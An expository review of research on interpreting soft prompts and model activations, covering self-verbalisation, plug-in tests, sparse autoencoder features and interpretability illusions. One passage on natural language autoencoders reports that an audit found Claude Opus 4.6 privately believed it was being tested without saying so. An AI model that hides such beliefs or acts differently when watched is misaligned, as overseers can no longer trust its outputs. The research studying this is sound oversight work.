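The controls show that not just any disturbance will revive an erased concept. But the pattern itself could be supplying the concept, since it comes from a model that still has it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much the edited models retained.

Recovery without any trained or borrowed input avoids this problem. For the extra-randomness column, Lu and colleagues kept the ordinary prompt and added noise that contained no information about the target. They kept the picture most similar to the target from several attempts, but choosing the best of even 100 pictures adds less than seven bits of information, far too few to describe a church. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) likewise reports that a prompt that seems safe with one standard random start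 may bring back the erased concept with another. In these cases, nearly everything specific to the concept must come from the edited model. These recoveries therefore support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that most existing erasure methods steer a model away from a concept without removing it. They are better evidence for it than recoveries with trained vectors, even though trained vectors succeed more often.

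## Asking a language model to describe the vector

In Trabucco and colleagues' image models, a vector close to "strawberry" came to represent a sombrero only in the later layers of the text encoder. If a soft prompt gets its meaning as the network processes it, the words nearest to it at the input are a poor guide to that meaning. Several groups have therefore had a language model process the vectors and then describe them in ordinary text. Their results are the best evidence so far that people can read soft prompts. Some of the descriptions are accurate, and some reproduce most of a vector's effect when used as a prompt. But language models can write a plausible description from very little information, so researchers need a control to find out how much of it came from the vectors.

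### Copying a prompt into a request for a description

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which runs the same model twice:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the internal vectors at the prompt's positions after a chosen layer.
2. Start a second run on a text that describes several other classification tasks, each with its answer labels, and ends in a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
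3. At a chosen layer of the second run, replace the internal vectors of the x's with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the saved vectors as a task description, it should write out a description and a set of labels in the same format.

They tried this on the five classification tasks that Khashabi and colleagues had used to show how misleading nearest words can be. For each task, they trained 12 prompts of 7 to 56 vectors from different random starts, on Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters. They excluded the question-type task, TREC, from their results because both the prompts and the descriptions were poor.

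The best descriptions contained every answer label and scored 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, for word overlap with the closest of several correct descriptions. One prompt for film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and one for news produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

The descriptions improved as a soft prompt's accuracy rose during training, and longer prompts tended to produce better descriptions. This comparison serves as a control because the request for a description stayed the same while the soft prompts changed. If the model had only been guessing from the example tasks in the request, badly trained prompts would have produced equally good descriptions.

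The improvement may simply come from the labels, though. A prompt can't do well on these tasks until it makes the model output the right labels, and the labels nearly reveal the task. Anyone who sees "positive" and "negative" will guess that the task is about sentiment. Lester and colleagues had already found such labels among the words nearest to some prompts. For these tasks, an accurate description may therefore show only that the labels can be recovered from the prompt.

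Another experiment used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI contains accidental patterns that a model can use as shortcuts. For example, negations and vague words tend to go with particular answers. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI and this time asked the model which features the task uses to choose each label. Words with a known accidental link to an answer appeared more often than with untrained prompts. Two comparison groups, the most common words in the model's responses and a random selection from them, appeared slightly less often.

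They then checked the descriptions against the model's behaviour. Suppose that, among sentence pairs containing "outside", the second sentence follows from the first in 65%, but the model says it does in 70%. The model's bias for "outside" is then 5 percentage points. On average, the bias for such words was positive when they appeared in a description and around zero when they didn't. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹).

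So the descriptions contained information about how the prompts worked, not just about the task. The comparison words could have been better, since training on SNLI might make any word that is frequent there appear in the descriptions, whether or not it biases the model. The analysis also pooled many words and stages of training. A word with an especially strong link to one answer could appear in many descriptions and also bias the model under nearly every prompt. The descriptions would then reveal the biases of SNLI without showing which prompt had learned which bias.

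InSPEcT also depends heavily on the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that, on a 32-layer model, most of the 1,024 possible pairs of layers give nonsense, and that finding a good pair takes about 25 minutes of computing per task. The search compares the output with the true description, which someone studying an unknown prompt wouldn't have. When they chose the layers on one set of classification tasks and tested them on others, the descriptions contained none of the correct labels. InSPEcT described a prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument as one that told Shakespeare from Marlowe.

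### A new word and the plug-in test

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) presented the trained vector to the model as a new word. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the blank, and trained its embedding on 2,100 examples of answers with some property, such as being very short. They kept the rest of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fixed. Because the vector was trained as a word in a sentence, they could use it in other sentences and ask Gemma what it meant. They call Gemma's answer a *self-verbalisation*.

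One vector was trained on examples of wrong answers. When prompted to describe answers of this kind, Gemma produced the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to a shrug. The training data contained only questions and answers, with no description of what the answers had in common.

To find out whether such a description is more than an invention, Hewitt and colleagues put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. This is the *plug-in test*:

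score = (result with the description − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 15.8 would score 27.1/41.7, or 65%.

They tested single words, which they got by asking Gemma for synonyms, as well as longer descriptions. For the longer ones, Gemma answered twelve questions about the new word and a nearly identical set without it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then turned both sets of answers into one instruction. These are the scores on 100 new questions:

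| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
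| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the vectors. These behaviours are much easier to put into words than the reasoning habits in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompt. Still, an ordinary prompt can sometimes replace a trained vector almost completely.

The questionnaire results don't show that Gemma could explain the vector. A typical question contained the phrase used in training, "Give me a ___ answer", so the new word could affect how Gemma answered. If all the answers were short, Gemini could infer that the word makes answers short, even if Gemma had written nothing about length. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like", where Gemini may have relied on how often Gemma used the word. Asking for synonyms gives Gemini much less of this indirect evidence, and the synonyms scored far lower.

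A high score also doesn't mean that the description is right. The instruction for wrong answers consisted partly of telling Gemma to answer any question with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127% because the resulting answers were even more wrong than the training examples. A judge model rated only how wrong the answers were, so a confident false statement and a string of random letters could score the same. A stricter test would compare the probabilities that the model being tested gives to whole answers, as Melamed and colleagues did for their unreadable prompts.

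Other results suggest that the new words do behave somewhat like ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues got fairly good results when they combined two of them in one prompt or negated one. They also trained a word for a property with no everyday name: being an answer to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when prompted with five examples instead.

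### "Give me a lack answer"

The plug-in test began by accident. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a new word for one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "absence", "no" and "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the same research, says that the team thought "lack" was a failure until they tried it. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than the main ingredients and the word "Repeat".

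Across many questions, "lack" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. According to the post, "lack" matched the terse tone of the trained word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did. Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that have a similar effect on models but seem unrelated to a human reader.

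A synonym can pass the plug-in test and still mislead a reader about what the vector does. "Lack" scored 65%, but a person who got it as the translation would misunderstand the vector. Several words can also pass for the same vector. For one-sentence answers, "statement" scored 86% and "text" scored 60%, while "record" scored zero. The test can therefore reject a bad candidate, but it can't single out one word as the vector's name.

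Some of the synonyms may not come from training. The vector for short answers started at the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's top synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The vector for frequent use of "like" started at "single", and its top synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both lists describe the starting word, a weakness that nearest-word projection shares.

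For short answers, using the starting word and asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap. "Exact" closed 36%, so much of the effect of "exact" may come from requesting any particular kind of answer. To show that "lack" is special, one would have to try a few hundred random words in the same sentence and count how many shorten the answers as much. "Lack" also affects Gemini, so its effect isn't a quirk of Gemma's embedding table, but both models come from Google, and models from other companies might respond differently.

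### The right labels around the wrong task

Kongsomjit and colleagues took a more direct approach and trained a translator. They first trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for many tasks whose descriptions they knew. They then added a small LoRA to a copy of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it to write the description when given the vectors. This method doesn't require choosing layers, and the translator can be used on any new soft prompt for the same model.

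One translator learned from thousands of artificial classification tasks, each with five related labels, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula". For tasks it hadn't seen, its output contained 80% of the correct labels on average. It also recovered 83% of the labels for TREC, the task on which InSPEcT had failed.

A second translator was trained on a more varied set of 539 tasks and wrote full instructions. One task was to decide whether one event could be the result of another and answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator gave these labels but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes. For a prompt that separated subjective sentences from objective ones, it again gave the right labels but described reviews of food sold on Amazon. For film reviews with five grades, it described sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. The translator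 seems to have recovered the labels in the first two cases and based everything else on tasks like those in its training.

A fluent description can be partly made up. The invented plot holes read as well as the correct labels, and nothing in the text indicates which part came from the vectors.

Used as prompts, the translator's descriptions retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance in Kongsomjit and colleagues' tests. The descriptions scored about 0.22 on overlap between the model's output and the correct answer, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13%, and a generic prompt that only asked for the best prediction did worse. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the generic prompt, so their success doesn't come merely from giving the model an instruction.

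The 32% understates how well the translator reads the vectors, because true descriptions of the tasks did only somewhat better as prompts. On the training tasks, the original instructions scored about 0.2, so most of the drop from 0.70 occurs with any description, including a perfect one. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples can also pick up the expected answer format and other patterns that a task description leaves out. It is better to judge the translator's descriptions against the true ones, and they came close.

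In another respect, the figure is generous, because the researchers generated ten descriptions for each task, tried them all on the task's training examples and kept the best. This selection adds information about the task that didn't come from the vectors. Giving the translator a soft prompt for a different task and choosing the best of ten in the same way would show how much the selection contributes.

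A quarter of the descriptions did at least as well as the true one, so a description that works well as a prompt isn't necessarily faithful. The descriptions also lost no performance on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which suggests that they work as ordinary language and not as a code that only Llama responds to. InSPEcT's descriptions did worse than the generic prompt on that model.

Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned only to describe the task. A description such as "classify each review as positive or negative" would be equally correct for a prompt that makes the model use the whole review and for one that makes it rely on the last adjective. The translator's training data contained no descriptions of how a prompt works, and these would be hard to collect because people don't know what procedure each soft prompt uses. InSPEcT's experiment with SNLI came closer to providing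 such a description.

### Repeating the recipe without the vectors

The most direct way to find out how much a description owes to the vectors is to leave them out and do everything else again. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports this control for its object-detection prompts. When the researchers simply asked the model what the trained vectors meant, it tended to describe the space character from which they had started. They therefore used a longer method, called Soft2Hard:

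1. Put the vectors in the model's input and have it describe the objects to be detected in each training image.
2. Have the model condense these descriptions into one instruction.
3. Give the original model this instruction, without the vectors, and test it on new images.

For the control, they ran the same steps with no vectors at any point. These are the average detection scores over 20 kinds of picture:

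| Prompt | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the vectors | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the vectors | 12.5 |
| Trained vectors | 14.7 |

Without the control, one would conclude that the instruction had captured 1.7 of the 3.9 points that the vectors add, or 44%. But 1.4 of those 1.7 points come from having the model look at the training images and describe them. The vectors account for only 0.3 points, or 8% of their own effect. (The 14.7 is slightly too high, because the researchers chose where to place the vectors using the test images.)

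The average also hides large differences between kinds of picture. The vectors raised scores for ten kinds, by 1.9 points on average, and lowered them for the other ten, by 1.4. Aerial pictures gained the most, going from 5.5 to 9.6, and documents went from 8.2 to 10.8. The model had done badly on both without the vectors, so there may have been more room to improve. Some of these differences could be noise, though, since gains and losses were evenly split and the researchers treat differences of less than a point for one kind of picture as ties.

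A method that searches for good written prompts without using a soft prompt also reached 12.5, so an instruction written without the vectors can score as well as one written with their help. The trained vectors carried over to a newer version of the model better than the instructions did, scoring higher on 18 of the 20 kinds of picture. The written instructions therefore lacked most of what made the vectors useful on that model.

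Nobody has published such a clean comparison for the other methods described here, but the result suggests how to interpret them. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, Gemini saw Gemma's answers both with and without the new word, so it could discount what Gemma would have written anyway. It is hard to tell from the final instruction's score whether it did. Plugging in an instruction based only on the answers without the new word would settle this.

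The arithmetic prompts in *Your Model Already Knows* are a simpler case, with no images to describe. When the researchers asked about the ten vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When they put the numbers 53 and 93 after the vectors, as in training, and asked for the task prompt, the model output "What is the sum of the two numbers". For a multiplication prompt followed by the same numbers, they asked the model to rewrite the text in its own words, and it output "Multiply 53 by 93."

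The first answer could have been a guess from the surrounding text, since two numbers with no instruction might suggest addition. The second is harder to explain that way, because multiplication is a less obvious guess. The wording of the request changed along with the vectors, but neither wording mentioned an operation, so the vectors probably determined the description in these examples. However, how well a prompt worked did not predict how well the model described it. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the right sum 96% of the time, yet it was the prompt the model most often mistook for a different task, continuing a sequence.

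### Starting from a definition

With most soft prompts, nobody knows the correct description, so it is hard to tell whether a model has found it. *Concept Tokens* avoids this problem by starting from a known concept. The researchers collected definitions of the concept, replaced its name with a new token throughout, and trained the token's embedding so that a frozen Llama-3.1-8B could predict the definitions. They could then compare the vector with the word it had replaced.

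The first concept was hallucination, a model's habit of making up facts. Its vector learned from 20 paragraphs written by another model. The researchers then asked Llama 1,000 factual questions with different instructions:

| Instruction | Correct | Made up | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| Generate (new token) | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| Do not generate (new token) | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
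| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |
| Same, with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

Telling Llama not to generate the new token had almost the same overall effect as giving it the full definitions, so the vector and the text would count as equivalent under the plug-in test. But they often led to different results on the same question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two wordings of the same instruction might not agree much better, and without that comparison it's hard to say how low 0.35 is.

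The instruction also did less than its name suggests. Llama made up fewer answers mainly because it answered fewer questions, and the share of its answers that were correct hardly changed.

The second concept, recasting, is a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Llama recast 62% of the pupils' answers that contained errors when the instruction used the new token, and 17% when it used the word "recasting". With the word "recasting", it mostly corrected pupils explicitly. With the full definitions in the prompt, it recast 94%.

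So the vector's effect was more like that of the definitions than that of the word. Llama may connect "recasting" with the technique only weakly or not at all, in which case there was no existing concept for the vector to match. The definitions would then have supplied, through the vector, what the word lacked. Someone who translated the vector as "recasting" would name the technique correctly but be wrong about how Llama uses that name.

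A third experiment compared a real tower with an invented one, much as Chen and colleagues did with their invented authors. The researchers trained one vector on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about a nonexistent "Austral Tower" in Montevideo, and tried ten prompts with each. With the Eiffel Tower vector, Llama wrote accurate summaries and correctly named who had built the tower. With the other vector, it described an important landmark in Montevideo but often got the names, dates and heights wrong.

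Both articles contained the facts, so if training had stored them in the vectors, the descriptions of both towers should have been accurate. The difference suggests that the Eiffel Tower vector mostly brought out facts that Llama had already stored. Chen and colleagues' vectors could carry invented facts because each was trained to produce one particular answer. A vector trained on many passages evidently retains the general theme but loses the details. The test was small and the researchers judged the answers themselves, but it is one of the few that check a model's descriptions against a case where the model couldn't have known the facts beforehand.

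### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers who translate a model's ordinary internal activity into text also have to check whether the text reflects that activity or is made up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes training two copies of a model together. One copy turns a vector of internal activity into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. This is similar to building a plug-in test into training, since a description is rewarded only if it carries enough information to recover the vector. The descriptions became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.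 The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

Nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful or even readable. The second copy only has to be able to decode the text, and "lack" shows that a word can work between models while misleading people. Simpler tools, which read out single words from a model's middle layers, also pick up noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that discards poor sources of readings and filters out spurious words. In early tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly is becoming more urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing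 it down.

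## Comparing a soft prompt with the model's internal features

A model's description of a soft prompt may depend little on the prompt's vectors, so researchers also look for the concept in the model's internal activity. If a soft prompt imitates the instruction "Be concise.", they can check whether it activates the same internal features as the written words. A small study from April 2026 did this with Gemma 3 4B and found that two soft prompts with almost the same effect on the model's answers activated very different features.

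### Splitting activity into features

At every layer, a model represents each token by a vector of activity, and the individual numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites such a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that makes it fire. The activity at a Spanish greeting, for example, might come out as 4 times a "Spanish" feature plus 2 times a "greeting" feature. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a common version of what training minimises:

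loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of |z_i| over all features)

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the vector rebuilt from the features, and z_i is the strength of feature i. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The autoencoder is trained on activity from ordinary text, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the model is in a state that ordinary text doesn't produce.

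Written instructions activate recognisable features. *SAIF* (2025) found features for translation instructions that fired on words such as "translate" and "French", although the words behind the 14th and 15th strongest features seemed irrelevant. Feature labels can also be misleading. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a feature can seem to detect reasoning when it only fires on words common in reasoning. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the value of sparse autoencoders as still under debate.

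### Before the message or inside a sentence

The April study, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, trained soft prompts of four vectors to match Gemma's output probabilities when given a written instruction. That instruction gave the researchers a correct description to compare with Gemma's own.

They first put the vectors in the usual place, before the user's message. The prompt for "Be concise." closed 97% of the gap in output probabilities, but Gemma could barely describe it. Its top answer was "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." Other answers, such as "Rewrite.", were unrelated to length. For a prompt that made Gemma reply in Spanish, every description was in Spanish, because the vectors also changed how Gemma wrote the descriptions.

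The researchers then trained the vectors inside a sentence, a method they call contextualisation. Each training step put the vectors in the blank of one of several frames, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___." and "You should ___." The framed prompt for conciseness closed 99% of the gap, and Gemma's descriptions of it included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." Gemma now described the Spanish prompt in English, as "Please respond in Spanish." and "Speak in Spanish."

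The frames were the same for both targets, so the words "concise" and "Spanish" must have come from the vectors. Hewitt and colleagues also trained their new words inside a sentence, and the April study suggests that this is why Gemma could describe them.

### Ballard and the Bijagalese windjammer

The third target had no written instruction. The researchers added a steering vector, a fixed direction, to Gemma's internal activity, which shifted it from its usual helpful manner towards that of a literary narrator. Asked about a perfect morning, the steered model wrote about "the damp of the sea-slate clinging to the window". The researchers then trained soft prompts to imitate this style. The prompt in front of the message closed 76% of the gap and the framed one closed 66%, so the frame reduced the effect here.

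Gemma described the framed prompt as "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." It also produced "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer." Neither Jagthos nor the windjammer seems to exist. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), an earlier summary of the same work, also lists William S. Burroughs among the answers and treats them as complementary descriptions of one complex style.

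That reading is plausible for Ballard and the brooding narrator. The invented names are harder to assess, since a model imitating an extravagant narrator will probably give extravagant answers to any question. The plug-in test would help. If "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer" made an unsteered Gemma write similar prose, the phrase would at least work as an instruction, as "lack" did for short answers. The study doesn't report such a test. The test would add little in the conciseness case, because Gemma had returned the original instruction word for word.

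### Similar effects, different features

The researchers used sparse autoencoders at four layers and found the largest differences at layer 17, in the middle of the network. This table gives the number of features active there for each original target, and how many of them each soft prompt shared:

| Target | Active for the original | Shared by the prompt before the message | Shared by the framed prompt |
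|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Reply in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary steering vector | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The first conciseness prompt shared five features with the instruction, most of which detect noise and anomalies. The framed prompt shared 36, including features labelled "conciseness / summary" and "length / brevity". The framed Spanish prompt also activated relevant features, for Spanish questions and for answering in languages other than English.

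Two prompts that close 97% and 99% of the same gap can therefore put the model in very different internal states. A soft prompt that produces the same behaviour as an instruction doesn't necessarily work in the same way.

Research on steering vectors suggests the same. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the size of steering vectors with the change in activity that naturally occurs when the task changes. The vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. At those sizes they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively, but when scaled to the size of the natural change they did very little. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) cites earlier geometric measurements in which written instructions, worked examples and soft prompts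 could adapt a model through different internal mechanisms.

However, the feature counts may exaggerate the difference between the two conciseness prompts. At layer 17, the reconstruction error for the prompt in front of the message was about 50 times that for random real tokens, so the autoencoder could hardly represent its activity. That activity could still contain information about brevity in a form that the autoencoder has no feature for. The comparison also covers only activity at the soft prompt itself. Both prompts may have led to the same state by the time Gemma writes its answer, since later layers can change what a trained vector represents, as they did in Trabucco and colleagues' image models.

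### What the frame contributes

Even the framed conciseness prompt shared only 7% of the instruction's features. This figure may understate the similarity, because it gives a weak, peripheral feature the same weight as the one for brevity. It also depends on how many features a soft prompt activates in total. The framed prompt for the literary style activated 92 features, and 73 of them were also active for the steering vector. Those 73 were most of the prompt's features but only 2% of the steering vector's. A high overlap can also mean very little. The unframed prompt shared all 21 of its features with the steering vector, but all 21 were detectors of noise and anomalies.

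Some of the overlap may come from the frame, since "Be concise." and "Be ___." share a word and a grammatical structure. The prompt in front of the message had no such context. One feature that fires on command verbs in a user's message was active for the framed prompts on all three targets. Counting the shared features with an unrelated word, such as "polite", in the blank would show how much of the overlap depends on the meaning of the vectors.

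The researchers also didn't switch off the shared features. If suppressing the brevity feature made Gemma's answers longer again, that would show the soft prompt works through that feature. Without this test, we can't rule out that the feature is active but contributes nothing to the shorter answers.

Whether the frame finds a readable concept or creates one depends on the target. Gemma surely had a representation of conciseness before the experiment, since the written instruction activates features for it. In that case, the frame seems to have steered training towards vectors that use the existing representation. But this produced a different prompt with the same effect rather than making the unframed prompt readable, so an auditor can't use this method to translate someone else's unframed prompt. The auditor could train a framed prompt to imitate it, but the result would describe the behaviour,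 not the vectors that produced it.

For the literary style, the frame may have added to what the soft prompt encodes. The steering vector's strongest features fired on words for tone, such as "hypnotic" and "decadent", and neither soft prompt activated any of these features. The framed prompt instead made features for proper names more prominent and activated one for first-person literary writing, which the steering vector had not activated. The researchers conclude that the framed prompt encodes something like becoming a named character and reveals the persona behind the style. But training may have found a character because one fits naturally in a frame such as "Be ___.", and it might have found a tone if the frame had been something like "Write in a ___ tone".

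These findings come from a handful of targets and one small model, and the study reports no repeated training runs. They show that a soft prompt can have a correct, readable description, which many earlier results had made doubtful, but not that soft prompts trained in the usual way have one.

### Concepts proposed by another model

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of features, and a large reconstruction error reveals when the list doesn't fit. Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, use a list written for the task at hand, which makes a bad fit much harder to notice. Their method has four steps:

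1. Ask GPT-4o to describe each answer class, for example with "describe what a positive review looks like".
2. Select a varied and representative set of these descriptions as the candidate concepts.
3. Turn each concept into a vector with a text encoder, and write the soft prompt P as a weighted sum of these vectors, P ≈ CQ, where C holds the concept vectors and Q the weights.
4. Adjust both C and Q by gradient descent, so that the model gives the right labels and its output resembles its output with the original soft prompt.

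They support the method with a lemma that some C and Q can come arbitrarily close to any soft prompt. This is trivially true when there are at least as many concepts as prompt vectors, because C can contain the prompt vectors. The lemma therefore doesn't connect the soft prompt with the text of any concept. The fourth step doesn't keep a concept's vector near its text either, so after training, the vector labelled "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success" may have a quite different effect from those words. Khashabi and colleagues' anchored prompts showed how much a vector's effect can change even when it stays close to a word.

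The results fit this concern. On IMDB film reviews, with one prompt vector and the larger BERT, average accuracy over five training set sizes was 77.6% for the original prompts and 80.1% for the concept versions. A second round of training on the correct labels could easily produce this gain, while a faithful translation has no obvious reason to beat the original.

The list of candidates largely determines what the explanation can be. For a story about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal, the top three concepts were about live sports coverage, match statistics and profiles of athletes. GPT-4o had written these concepts from the class name "sports", and the method draws an explanation only from the concepts for the story's own class. The concepts would therefore sound just as apt if the soft prompt had learned to recognise sports stories by some accidental cue. Ju and colleagues' word mixtures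 had a milder form of this problem, since their candidate words came from the task's data.

The explanations also contain mistakes. For a story about rising oil prices, the top concept was "Breaking news on mergers and acquisitions." Chen, Li and He acknowledge that the selected concepts are noisy and suspect that soft prompts rely on shortcuts. Repeating the procedure with unrelated concepts, such as cooking or the weather, would be a useful control. If those concepts reproduced the soft prompt's performance equally well after training, the original concepts would not explain the soft prompt.

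### A hidden path to the right answer

Researchers who change a model's internal activity face a similar problem and have argued about it in more detail. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, replace part of its internal activity with activity from another input, and check whether the output changes to match. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which this replacement has the desired effect. Like soft prompt training, DAS selects vectors by their effect on the output.

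Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three internal values (x, 0, x), and outputs their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, which is always x. The third value carries the information, the first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

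Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from an input of 5. Replacing the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead patch along the direction halfway between the first two values. Because the first value differs between the inputs, this patch changes both values and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5. This patch looks just as successful, but it works by making the second value nonzero, when it is 0 for every real input.

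Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, and it has to name Mary as the person who receives it. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how far patching along it reduced the preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name. They searched in one feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream, the running total that each layer passes to the next:

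| What they replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Activity along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the direction's disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. Removing it should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They call such results an interpretability illusion. They don't reject DAS, because it found a direction in the residual stream that passed their tests.

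In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the test, the evidence and the word "illusion". They point out that the third value in the toy network, which is plainly the right answer, also fails the test. If we remove its disconnected part, the remaining direction is shorter than one unit, and the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. If we scale that direction back to unit length, the patch gives 5, but the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network with or without rescaling.

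Wu and colleagues object that, in the GPT-2 evidence, the patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer alone. That is reasonable in general, but such a weak effect is a poor example of a misleading success. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only learn to return that one answer. Soft prompts trained on a single target text have the same weakness.

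Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard an unusual pathway as a fact about the network worth discovering, while Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the illusory direction in their toy network becomes the faithful one when the coordinates are rotated.

Later experiments support the worry but suggest that hidden pathways may be uncommon. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from a model's natural activity from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to know when a patch had used one. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes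 depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of a kind visible in single neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches showed signs of a comparable pathway. But when a restricted version of DAS was applied to a larger Qwen model, about 30% of its successes at matching verbs to subjects were suspicious.

### What carries over to soft prompts

Patching overwrites a model's activity midway through its computation, whereas a soft prompt enters at the input and the model computes everything that follows. The resulting activity can still be unnatural, because the input did not appear in training. The reconstruction error for the unframed conciseness prompt suggests that this prompt did produce unnatural activity.

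A small reconstruction error doesn't show that a soft prompt works the same way as the written instruction. Liu and Chen tried to identify patches that worked through planted pathways by measuring their distance from natural activity. In the "he" or "she" task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance because these patches were often closer to natural activity than the others. Framed soft prompts could likewise produce normal-looking activity and still work differently from the written instruction.

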